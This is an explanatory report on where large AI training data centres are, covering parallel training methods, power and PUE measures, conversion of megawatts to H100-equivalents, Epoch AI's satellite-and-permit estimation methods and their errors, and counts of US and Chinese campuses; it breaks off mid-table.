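# Where AI Training Data Centres Are, and How Multi-Site Training Withstands Outages

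## What an AI training campus is and how its size is stated

An AI training campus is a building or group of nearby buildings that has a single owner or operator, holds AI chips, and can be used to train AI models. The chips are mostly GPUs (graphics processing units, chiefly from Nvidia), along with custom designs such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The largest campuses now have an electrical capacity of around a gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts (MW), which is more than the city of San Diego draws on average. Epoch AI, a research organisation, lists 99 campuses in its public database, most of them in the United States. The location of campuses affects which countries can train the largest models and what happens to training during an outage. A training run on a single campus stops when that campus loses power. Running it across several campuses requires keeping distant buildings synchronised.

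### What a training run does with thousands of chips

For this purpose, a language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them in steps. At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model, measure how wrong its predictions were, and compute a gradient, which shows whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error. The software then adjusts all the parameters slightly and moves on to the next batch.

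The simplest way to put more chips to work on this is data parallelism. The developer makes N copies of the model and gives each copy a different share of the batch. Copy number i computes a gradient gᵢ from its own share. The copies then exchange results over the network until every one of them holds the average:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Each copy applies the same update. In the simplest version, the new parameters are w − ηg, where w is the current parameters, η is the step size and g is the averaged gradient. Because the copies started identical and made the same change, they remain identical. If each copy processed an equal share of the batch, g is also, apart from rounding, the gradient that a single machine would have computed from the whole batch, so splitting the work this way does not change what the model learns.

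No copy can begin the next step until it receives the average, which is not complete until the slowest copy has finished. This is called synchronous training. In *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs*, Si, Balaji and colleagues (2025) describe the system that Meta built for it, and put the scale of leading runs at more than 100,000 GPUs working in lockstep.

Copying alone fails for large models, because one copy does not fit on one chip. Two trillion parameters at one byte each take up 2,000 gigabytes. A current Nvidia B200 chip has 186 gigabytes of usable memory, and training also needs room for gradients and other working data. Engineers therefore split each copy over many chips. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-offs between the main ways of dividing the work, which put very different loads on the network. Tensor parallelism divides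 the arithmetic inside each layer, so the chips must swap intermediate results at every layer, many times per step. Pipeline parallelism gives each group of chips consecutive layers. It needs little communication but leaves chips idle while the pipeline fills and drains. Data parallelism needs one exchange of gradients per step, and the chips can do much of that exchange while they are still computing.

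Real training runs combine these methods. *Agora* (2026), a paper on training over the internet, reports that Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs with tensor, pipeline and data parallelism, plus a fourth kind that splits long texts. It also reports that DeepSeek-V3's developers relied on pipeline parallelism and on spreading the model's specialised sub-networks over many chips, without using tensor parallelism.

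The mix of parallelism methods depends on how the chips are connected. In Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 B200 chips, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to others in the rack, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72*. Its network card for traffic outside the rack runs at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second, one eighteenth as much. Delay also grows with distance. In Meta's network, Si and colleagues report that messages between racks take 7 times as long as messages within one rack, those between zones of a building 15 times as long, and those between buildings 30 times as long. Tensor parallelism, which needs constant communication, therefore uses the closest links, while the once-per-step exchange between copies of the model uses the long ones.

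### Why one large site, and why power became its measure

All this favoured packing the chips together, though distance itself adds little delay. Light in optical fibre covers a kilometre in about five microseconds, so the 4,800 km network in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* adds some 24 milliseconds to steps that last around five seconds. Volume is the harder problem, because the gradients of the whole model have to cross the link at every step. A business internet line of 10 gigabits per second could move the gradients of a 560-million-parameter model in a second, but the largest models are thousands of times bigger.

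Dedicated fibre can carry far more, and Epoch AI concluded that very large runs over many distant sites are feasible, though it expected companies to prefer a single campus where they can get one. Each long link adds a possible point of failure, each extra site needs its own permits, and scheduling and saving the state of the run become more complicated. A single campus can also run training methods that communicate too heavily for a scattered cluster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, published when its database launched, made the best guess that single-site training would remain the norm for two years, but called this "far from clear".

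A single campus needs a great deal of electricity in one place, which is mostly why people state its size in megawatts. One NVL72 rack draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre. Epoch AI projected that AI data centres in the United States would need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average US generation and 2.5% of China's, but half of France's and 90% of Britain's. In the United States, grid connection requests for 200 MW or more take over 55 months to process, so a developer with money for chips may still lack the power to run them.

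Power is also a practical unit because a building's electrical capacity changes less often than the chips inside it, and outsiders can estimate that capacity from cooling equipment and permits. Companies also use power to state their capacity. OpenAI, for example, has stated that its total computing capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later, and about 1.9 at the end of 2025.

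### IT power, facility power and the 100 MW line

A figure like OpenAI's can mean two things. IT power is the capacity available to servers, storage and network equipment. Total facility power adds cooling, losses in power conversion, lighting and other overhead. The ratio between them is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

peak PUE = total facility power ÷ IT power

Epoch AI's record for Stargate Abilene, the campus in Texas that OpenAI uses, shows 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of total facility power when two buildings were operating. The ratio of facility power to IT power, called peak PUE, was therefore 1.4. Where Epoch AI has no specific evidence, it assumes a ratio of 1.2 for hyperscalers (the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else. The 99 sites in its data total 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3.

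Peak PUE is easy to confuse with ordinary PUE, which compares energy used over a period, often a year, rather than capacity. Cooling works hardest on hot days, so a site's peak ratio tends to be higher than its average. Google's data centres averaged 1.09 in 2025, and using that figure to size a grid connection would probably make it too small.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts OpenAI's gigawatt figures into computing capacity, and the result depends on whether those figures refer to IT power or facility power. If they refer to IT power, which Epoch AI considers 90% likely, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. If they refer to facility power, it had the equivalent of just over a million.

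The same ambiguity can move a site across a size threshold. A campus with 80 MW of IT power is a 112 MW facility at a peak PUE of 1.4 and a 96 MW facility at 1.2, so whether it exceeds 100 MW of facility power depends on how efficient its cooling is. Conversely, a 100 MW facility has room for 71 MW of IT equipment at 1.4 and 83 MW at 1.2. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a threshold of roughly 100 MW of IT power once the site is finished, with a lower one outside the United States. The 100 MW threshold is equivalent to 120 to 140 MW of facility power. Two lists of "data centres over 100 MW" can therefore include different sites, even if their compilers agree about each one, because one list counts IT power and the other counts facility power.

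Both kinds of power are capacities, meaning the most a site can draw. Actual draw is lower, and published figures often confuse the two. Epoch AI's overview describes Colossus 2, a campus in Memphis, as "drawing 1,246 MW", but that figure is its IT capacity. The same overview puts average consumption at 60–80% of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. Uptime Institute's *Capacity allocation and the next generation of AI-era KPIs* (2026) adds that training clusters often run near their peak for long periods, while inference (running finished models for users) rises and falls more like ordinary computing. The US Department of Energy's *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report 2025 Update* also treats an AI server's rated power, idle power, utilisation and annual average power as separate quantities. A 100 MW facility would use 876 gigawatt-hours a year at constant full load, but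 roughly 530 to 700 in practice. Converting between capacity and electricity use therefore requires knowing the utilisation.

The stated size of a campus may also include capacity that has not been built. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, had about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026 by Epoch AI's estimate, and 1,925 MW planned for 2028. Either number can appear as the size of the site. Plans also shrink: the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute considers the giant projects that companies proposed between 2021 and 2024 and that remained in planning or development. It expects 51% of them to end up smaller than planned or not to go ahead. Only 3% were outright cancellations, so most of the doubtful capacity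 was still officially planned. To guard against counting such capacity, Epoch AI lists a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks reasonably likely, a check that tallies of announcements lack.

### From megawatts to chips to H100-equivalents

Megawatts measure the supply to a site, and what a developer wants from it is computation. The common unit for that is the H100-equivalent (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that leading developers now use for much of their training. Epoch AI's methodology gets there in two moves:

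number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead factor)

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

The overhead factor covers everything in the IT load except the AI chips. Epoch AI's value of 1.74 combines the rest of the server (ordinary processors, memory and networking) with a further factor of 1.14 for equipment outside the AI servers.

Each B200 chip, at 1,200 watts, accounts for 1,200 × 1.74 = 2,088 watts of IT power, so 1 MW of IT power supports 1,000,000 ÷ 2,088 ≈ 479 chips. At about 2.5 H100e per chip, that is roughly 1,200 H100e per megawatt.

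The inputs are consistent with Nvidia's ratings. Nvidia rates the 72-chip rack at 720 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, or 10 per chip (a petaFLOPS is a thousand trillion operations per second). That rating assumes sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the nominal speed by skipping zeros. As far as Epoch AI knows, most frontier training runs do not use sparsity, so the per-chip figure should be halved to 5 petaFLOPS. Nvidia's figure for the H100 also assumes sparsity, and halving it reduces it from 3.958 to 1.979 petaFLOPS. Each chip in the rack is therefore 2.53 times as fast as an H100. B200s sold outside these racks are a little slower, at about 2.3 H100e, but Epoch AI finds that most B200s go into the racks.

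The power figure is the less certain input. SemiAnalysis also gives 1,200 watts for the chip itself, but its total per chip is 1,870 watts including a share of cooling, while Epoch AI's is about 2,090 watts without cooling. At the lower figure, a megawatt would power 535 chips, or about 1,350 H100e. The gap of about 12% is acceptable for comparing countries but too large for fine comparisons between two campuses.

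If the megawatt refers to facility power, the result must be divided by the peak PUE, which lowers it from about 1,200 H100e to roughly 1,000 at a PUE of 1.2 and 865 at 1.4. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses a third kind of megawatt, which counts only the chips' rated power. A data centre's total draw is about twice that.

The conversion also depends heavily on which chips a site holds. The first three rows below use Epoch AI's figures for power and speed. The last row uses the specification for Nvidia's new Rubin chips, in which Nvidia lists 40,000 chips for a 100 MW "AI factory" but does not say whether the 100 MW includes cooling.

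| Chip | Power per chip, with overheads (W) | H100e per chip | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 | 1.00 | about 690 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 | 0.66 | about 750 |
| Nvidia B200 (in GB200 racks) | 2,090 | 2.53 | about 1,210 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2,500 | 8.8 | about 3,500 |

A 100 MW campus of Rubin chips would have about five times the computing capacity of a 100 MW campus of H100s. Because chips differ in computing capacity per megawatt, New Carlisle, which uses Trainium chips, ranks above Stargate Abilene in megawatts but below it in H100e.

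H100e also has a weakness, because it measures theoretical peak speed rather than the speed reached in training. Fan and colleagues trained a two-trillion-parameter model on 12,288 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the successor to the GB200, and reached 13 exaFLOPS of useful work. That is a little over 1 petaFLOPS per chip, or about a fifth of the 8-bit peak of even the older B200. Memory, networking and software determine how much of the peak speed a developer gets, and they differ between chip families. Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy.

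### Buildings, campuses and regions

A "site" can be anything from one hall to buildings spread across several towns. A single building at Stargate Abilene accounts for about 147 MW of facility power, so it would pass a 100 MW threshold alone. A campus is a group of such buildings. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart) and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. A lone building and a campus of eight therefore each count as one entry. Epoch AI's definition does not require a network between the buildings, so a campus total is not necessarily the size of any one cluster that could train a model. Where the network does exist, it can be very good. Meta, for example, connects neighbouring buildings with the same bandwidth ratio that it provides between zones inside one building.

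A region is a looser grouping of several campuses in the same part of a country. In 2024, SemiAnalysis described Google's clusters in Ohio and in Iowa and Nebraska as regions, and suggested that Google could link the two to train a single model. One failed substation might cut power to a building or a campus, but it takes something larger, such as a grid failure or a storm, to cut power to a region.

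Few large campuses are used only for training. Operators divide them between customers and run many jobs side by side, including experiments and inference. Even within a training programme, much of the computing may go to generating synthetic data and to having the model attempt tasks for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Both are easier to spread across several sites than the synchronous run described above. A campus's megawatts therefore indicate only the most training it could host, and outsiders seldom know how close it comes to that maximum. Epoch AI names users for 71 of the 96 sites in its data tables, some of them only as likely or speculative, and each user's share of a site is often secret.

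## How campuses over 100 megawatts are found and measured from satellite images and permits

Owners seldom publish the full capacity of a campus, but they cannot easily hide it. Almost all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, and the cooling equipment usually stands around the buildings or on their roofs, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI's database announcement, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), gives this visible equipment as a key reason outsiders can find large sites. Analysts combine the photographs with permits and company statements to estimate each site's power. Errors in this process carry over into any count of campuses by country.

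### Finding a site and telling it from a warehouse

The search for a campus usually starts with a tip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the sources of these tips as company announcements, news reports, social media, other firms' databases and Epoch's older list of GPU clusters, which already included Stargate Abilene. The data provider Aterio had reported the Goodnight campus, and a New York Times article led to a group of Amazon data centres in Mississippi.

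A news report may name only a county. In the Mississippi case, the analysts searched Madison County in Google Earth and found a large area of freshly cleared land with suitable buildings nearby. The design of the buildings matched that of an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the analysts also found data centres belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. When they cannot determine a location from images, they use AI tools to search for documents that give an address.

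From above, a data centre looks much like a warehouse or a factory, so Epoch AI looks for a combination of three features: cooling units, backup generators and a nearby substation. The cooling units are rectangular boxes with fans on top. The generators, mostly diesel, stand in a row along the side of the building, sometimes with visible exhaust stacks. A substation is expected because even a campus with its own power plant almost always connects to the grid eventually. In the United States a substation looks like a grey slab covered in electrical equipment, while in China it is often inside a building with only the cables showing.

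Ordinary data centres have all three features too, so the analysts check how much cooling a building has for its size. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) left out one zone of nearly identical buildings at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia because it had far fewer cooling towers than the other zones.

### Working out when a building starts running

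Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent but coarse, though they show when a developer clears land and roofs a building. Analysts need about 30 centimetres per pixel or better to count the fans on a cooling unit, so Epoch AI buys images from companies such as Vantor and Airbus. It sometimes adds drone video and thermal images.

It is harder to tell when a finished building begins to operate. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* explains how it dated each building. An image from 26 September 2025 showed Building 1 with equipment in place and many cars neatly parked outside, while trucks and construction machinery still surrounded Building 2. Four days later Crusoe, the developer, announced that the first phase was live. Epoch used the date of the image as the start of operations for Building 1. For Building 2 it used 24 December, the completion date in a Texas regulatory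 filing, which was consistent with an image from mid-January.

Buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete on 24 March 2026, but fewer cars were parked outside. In late April Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operational at the site. That fits two buildings of 103 MW each and rules out four, so the analysts moved the start of Buildings 3 and 4 to late May. An estimate based on the buildings' appearance in March would have been twice the campus's true capacity.

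Oracle told investors in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totalling 618 MW, but gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated that those two would start on 1 November, assuming they would need the same seven months that Building 3 had needed from a similar stage of construction. A quarter of the 824 MW now credited to the campus therefore depends on a short extrapolation.

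Google discloses less about its sites, so the dates are less certain. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the first building there began operating in April 2024, because its roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment for about five. If the construction timeline leaves doubt, an image may show direct signs of operation. Cottier and Bye looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured "ghosts" around the fans. The ghosts appear because the satellite's camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, and a turning blade moves between them.

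### From fans to megawatts

To turn photographs into power, Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Air-cooled chillers, which blow air over pipes, have one version of the model, and cooling towers, which evaporate water, have another. The rest is arithmetic:

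IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lighting, so their total capacity is somewhat greater than the IT power but less than total facility power. The cooling overhead, which is the ratio of cooling capacity to IT power, should therefore lie between 1 and the peak PUE.

Omaha provided a good test of the first term. One of Google's buildings there has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document states the flow of water through the towers as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

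144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%.

That agreement supports the step from fans to heat, but it does not test the step from heat to IT power, which makes a large difference at Omaha. Epoch AI estimates that each building there has only 79 MW of IT power, while its cooling capacity is 210.5 MW, or 2.7 times as much. Cooling overhead cannot plausibly explain that ratio, so something else must lower the estimate, possibly spare cooling towers or a limit on the building's electricity supply. An analyst who treated cooling capacity as IT power would have put a single building at about twice the 100 MW threshold, although its estimated IT power is below it.

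Identifying the units takes practice, and outsiders cannot learn it from the published method. That method covers the energy calculations but does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. Readers can inspect the calculations because Epoch AI links every site in its data to a spreadsheet.

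### Starting from the chips instead

Sometimes a company discloses how many chips a building holds. The analysts can then leave out the cooling altogether:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. Building 1 at Abilene has about 50,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Each chip draws about 1,830 watts, including its share of the server's power, so the building needs 50,000 × 1,830 × 1.14 watts, or about 104 MW. Crusoe had reported 103 MW per building, and Oracle's figure of 618 MW for six buildings also works out to 103 MW each.

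Epoch AI trusts this method more than the cooling model but can use it less often. The method can also go wrong because Nvidia's product names are ambiguous. A GB200 is strictly a module with two B200 chips, so reading "50,000 GB200s" literally would double the estimated size of the building. In the analysts' experience, people in the industry usually mean 50,000 individual chips.

Most sites have no disclosed chip count, so analysts estimate the IT power first, infer the likely chip from what the owner was buying about three months earlier, and divide by the power each chip needs. For example, they assume that a Google building that opened in early 2026 contains a mixture of the company's sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs. Because the chip count is derived from the power estimate, it can't be used to check that estimate. Epoch AI labels each chip count in its data as a company disclosure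 or an estimate, so users can tell which sites have stronger evidence. Estimates of computing capacity in H100e are subject to uncertainty about the chip type as well as the megawatts.

### What permits add

In the United States, diesel generators normally require an air-quality permit, and local governments often put the applications online. An application usually lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Operators have often installed enough backup to run the whole site at peak load, and in those cases the generators' combined capacity is a fair estimate of total facility power. This method is becoming less reliable because some of the largest AI campuses have much less backup than they would need to run at full load.

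Gas turbines need an air permit too, and many applications, including the one for the first two buildings at Abilene, contain blueprints, the planned number of buildings and the name of the facility's owner. The analysts also found a tax agreement for Goodnight, and for Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin they had a regional grid operator's list of expected new loads.

A permit records what a developer planned to build, possibly some years ago. A satellite image shows what is on the ground now, but capacity estimates based on it have a wide margin of error. Because permits and images are subject to different errors, agreement between them is stronger evidence than a second estimate of the same kind.

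Abilene is the best-documented case. Epoch AI collected six values for the total facility power of one building, some from direct reports and others from the cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. Eight buildings would total about 1.2 GW at 147 MW each, or 1.5 GW at 190 MW each. Oracle's later statement supports the lower figure, because 147 MW of facility power for 103 MW of IT power implies a peak PUE of 1.43, close to the expected 1.4.

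### How large the errors are

A cooling unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, but Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exact. Where it had some other reference, such as a chip count, the model's results fell between 77% and 118% of the reference value. The analysts had tuned the model partly on those references, so the close fit is weaker evidence of its accuracy. A further analysis suggests that about 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

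A factor of 1.4 means the range runs from the estimate divided by 1.4 to the estimate multiplied by 1.4. A site estimated at 120 MW could plausibly be anywhere from 86 to 168 MW, and one estimate in five would be off by more than this factor. The table below adds the chance that a site exceeds 100 MW, assuming that overestimates and underestimates are equally common and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

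| Estimated IT power (MW) | 80% range (MW) | Chance that the site exceeds 100 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 57–112 | about 20% |
| 100 | 71–140 | 50% |
| 120 | 86–168 | about 76% |
| 140 | 100–196 | 90% |
| 200 | 143–280 | over 99% |

Of ten sites estimated at 120 MW, two or three would on average turn out to be below 100 MW. Sites estimated at 80 MW would partly offset these errors, since about one in five is really above 100 MW. But a database with a cut-off near 100 MW leaves out most of these smaller sites, so its count lacks this correction.

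Measurement error can change how the largest campuses rank, even though they are all well above the 100-megawatt threshold. Epoch AI's late-November figure for Colossus 2 is only 1.2 times its figure for New Carlisle, so the general error rate alone leaves it uncertain which was larger. A total for many sites is more reliable than the estimate for any one of them, provided the errors are independent. If the model is wrong about a type of chiller, the estimates for all the sites that use it will be off in the same direction, and adding more sites will not help.

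Misidentifying the equipment can produce a much larger error. When Epoch AI first applied its cooling-tower model to a building at Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW. The analysts rejected that figure as unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the cooling units were air-cooled condensers. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, Fairwater pumps its hot water in a closed loop past 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across. The confusion is understandable because the fans on the Omaha cooling towers are about the same size, but a fan of that size removes much less heat without evaporation.

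Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the first building at 369 MW, a quarter of the mistaken figure. The new estimate is based on evidence including company disclosures and regulatory filings, and no longer uses the cooling model. The original figure was implausible enough to be rejected, but the same mistake at a smaller building might have turned 60 MW into a believable 240 MW.

The model can't size buildings with no obvious fans outside, such as Amazon's standard data centre, so Epoch AI has to use other evidence. Each of these Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. At roughly 870 watts per chip with overheads, 50,000 chips would need about 44 MW, so three such buildings would take a campus past 100 MW. Epoch AI expects the design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

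### Which sites enter the database

Epoch AI includes sites with roughly 100 MW or more of planned IT power, counting buildings within about 10 km of each other as one site. It focuses on sites that began operating in 2024 or later, with some exceptions, so it may miss older campuses that have since filled up with AI chips.

The lower threshold outside the United States gives the database a better geographical spread but makes counts of its entries misleading. A 60 MW site in Malaysia may qualify when an identical one in Ohio would not, and Epoch AI notes that its smallest entries are under 50 MW. To compare countries at 100 MW, a reader has to filter the entries by IT power and decide whether to use present or planned capacity. For example, Google Omaha had one building running and a present capacity of 79 MW until November 2024, when its capacity rose to 158 MW. It had met the rule for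 planned capacity all along.

The requirement that construction has begun applies to the whole campus, not to each building. At Omaha, the land for Buildings 4 and 5 was still empty in May 2026, but the two buildings account for 158 of the 395 MW that Epoch AI projects for the site in 2028. The share is larger at Fairwater Wisconsin, where Microsoft replaced its original plan for part of the site with a nine-building design. Contractors were still levelling the ground for those buildings in May 2026, but they make up about two thirds of the 2,263 MW that Epoch AI projects for the campus. That total makes Fairwater the largest planned campus in the database.

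Campuses can also miss their forecast dates. When the database launched in November 2025, it included a forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW of facility power in July 2026. Epoch AI's later records show that it had 412 MW of IT power at the end of that month, or somewhat under 600 MW of facility power, and passed 1 GW around the start of November. Meta's Prometheus was due to reach 1 GW in May 2026, but in late November it had 676 MW of IT power, which is less than 1 GW of facility power at a peak PUE of either 1.2 or 1.4. The forecast for Colossus 2 was more accurate. Epoch AI had expected 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and its estimate at the end of November was just under 1.5 million.

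### How much of the world's capacity the database covers

The database began with 13 American sites, which held about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that by July 2026 the database covered more than 60 sites and about 27% of capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44% for 86 sites in September. The latest estimate, for 3 December 2026, is 46%, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. Growth in coverage has slowed partly because worldwide capacity keeps rising, and the share increases only when the capacity covered grows faster than that total.

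Epoch AI calculates the percentage by dividing the estimated capacity at its sites by an estimated world total derived from chip sales. If the database covers 46% of the world's capacity, the true total is 2.2 times the capacity at its sites. At the ends of the interval, the true total is 1.3 or 3.3 times that capacity.

The 46% is a share of computing capacity, so it does not mean that more than half of all campuses over 100 MW are missing. The database probably includes a higher share of those campuses than of AI computing in general, because large sites attract reporters and are easy to see from orbit. Much of the remaining capacity may be in data centres below 100 MW, which are harder to find and can add up to a large total. The figure is also a world average, so it does not show whether coverage is equally good in Texas and in Inner Mongolia, which matters for any comparison between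 countries.

### Why Chinese sites are harder to assess

Satellites can photograph campuses in China as easily as in Texas, and the cooling model works on any fan of a known type, but permits and other documents are harder to find in some places. Epoch AI notes that the publication of permits varies between local governments even within the United States, and more so across the world. Its evidence includes regulatory filings for Abilene, Omaha and Fairwater Wisconsin, but none for the campus in Inner Mongolia, recorded as *Huawei Horinger*. A local government's announcement did help to date one building there.

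Company accounts supply less of the missing information in China than in America. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) point out that the largest tenant of Chinese data centres does not file the kind of annual report American regulators require, and that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange. Most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of China's total data centre capacity, including non-AI uses, differ by a factor of 15.

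For an individual Chinese site, analysts often have to rely on the cooling model, with little to check it against. They also have to infer the site's chips from estimates of Huawei's sales. The resulting 90% interval for Horinger's computing capacity is 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, a nearly fourfold range. Epoch AI's margin of error for its power estimates in general is a factor of 1.4, but the margin is probably wider for a Chinese site without permits.

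The lack of permits matters most for sites still being planned. An American permit application may state the number of buildings and generators before construction starts. Without one, analysts have to wait until land is cleared and walls go up, and even then they may not know how many more buildings will follow. Data on planned capacity is therefore likely to be less complete for China than for the United States, while the comparison of buildings already running is more reliable.

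## What site-by-site counts show for the United States, China and other countries

The United States has many more large AI campuses than any other country in Epoch AI's data. On 30 November 2026, the overview of that data covered 99 sites with 15.7 GW of IT power, but it gave no national totals and did not separate the sites that already exceeded 100 MW. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualisation of Epoch AI's figures, comes closest to a count by country. It shows that three of the 86 sites in the database in September 2026 were Chinese. Liang had also reported three in July, among more than 60 sites, so the database grew by up to 25 sites over the summer while the Chinese total stayed the same. By November, Epoch AI had records for at least four Chinese campuses: VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Huawei Horinger, Alibaba Zhangbei and Huawei Wuhu.

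These counts include every entry in the data, and some entries may be far below 100 MW. Globaia's copy of the data includes a 17 MW site in Atlanta and a 28 MW site in Dalton, Georgia, so Epoch AI does not apply its threshold of roughly 100 MW strictly, even in the United States. Other entries are still under construction. The five largest campuses, all American, total 4.4 GW, which leaves an average of 120 MW for the other 94 sites. Several dozen sites probably exceed 100 MW today, most of them American, but the exact number can't be determined from an average.

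The site records give a firmer minimum for China, where three campuses are estimated at 169 MW or more. Two others, Huawei Wuhu and a campus called Galaxy, very probably exceed 100 MW.

### Where sites cluster outside China

Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, Ohio and Virginia have seven each, and Nebraska and Iowa have four each. According to Epoch AI, many of the newer sites are near major power infrastructure and fibre networks in the Midwest and the South.

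Site counts by state are a poor guide to where the power is. Of the five largest campuses, only Stargate Abilene in Texas (824 MW) and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676 MW) are in those five states. The other three, Colossus 2 in Tennessee (1,246 MW), New Carlisle in Indiana (1,037 MW) and Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia (636 MW), hold almost a fifth of the IT power in the database. A campus can also depend on more than one state. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the owner installed gas turbines for the site just across the border in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner.

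The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW American data centre more than $500 million over its life, and that a company should be willing to pay double the American price of electricity to start a year earlier. It ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates highest among countries, largely because major projects move fastest there. The ranking measures how attractive a country is to build in, so it is weak evidence of how much capacity the Gulf states have installed. They are still trying to attract developers by offering energy and capital.

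In Malaysia, Epoch AI's overview names two sites, DayOne Nusajaya and DayOne Kempas, both in the southern state of Johor. The Carnegie Endowment found that all major publicly reported AI data centres in Europe combined appeared to hold less computing capacity than the single US site at New Carlisle. Entries in the database include a 42 MW site in Norway, run by the cloud company CoreWeave, and a 41 MW site in Melbourne, Australia.

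### The Chinese campuses

Three of the four Chinese campuses are in the north, in Inner Mongolia and neighbouring Hebei province, where land and electricity are cheap and the climate is cool. The largest with a published estimate is in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates its capacity at 221 MW and 123,000 H100e. VNET, the data centre company behind the campus, says it is oriented towards large language models and training. ByteDance may own and use the chips, but Epoch AI marks that as speculative.

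Four buildings there started operating between July and December 2025, assuming three months of fitting-out after each looked structurally complete. In the most recent image, from May 2026, a fifth building lacked only its roof and seemed likely to start operating by the end of the year, so the estimate of 221 MW may already be too low.

Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, Hebei, has abundant wind and solar power nearby. The county is part of "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a national programme that China launched in 2021. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) gives 169 MW of IT power across six buildings. In December 2025, some of the new chillers had snow in their fan holes and others did not. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow, so only some were running. Epoch AI counts the last three buildings from January 2026 and projects no further growth.

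Huawei Wuhu is in Anhui province, much closer to the big eastern cities. *China turns farmland into AI powerhouse to rival Stargate* (Chang and Li) describes a computing hub in Wuhu that Huawei shares with the three state telecom operators, serving Shanghai, Hangzhou, Nanjing and Suzhou. Cottier and Bye expect Huawei's campus there to match or slightly exceed Horinger, which has 81,000 H100e. They expect the same of Bayin Ulanqab, which is estimated to be 50% larger than Horinger, so Wuhu could also exceed Horinger by more than "slightly" suggests. If Wuhu uses the same Huawei chips as those two campuses, 81,000 H100e would need about 145 to 170 MW. That would put it above the 100 MW line, though this is less certain than a direct estimate from its cooling equipment would be.

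### Why equal power gives unequal computing capacity

Horinger and Zhangbei have almost the same IT power, but Horinger has two and a half times the computing capacity. The difference between Chinese and American campuses is even larger. The table uses Epoch AI's latest figures for each site.

| Campus | Main chips | IT power (MW) | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia B200, B300 | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |
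| Colossus 2 | Nvidia B200, B300 | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,180 |
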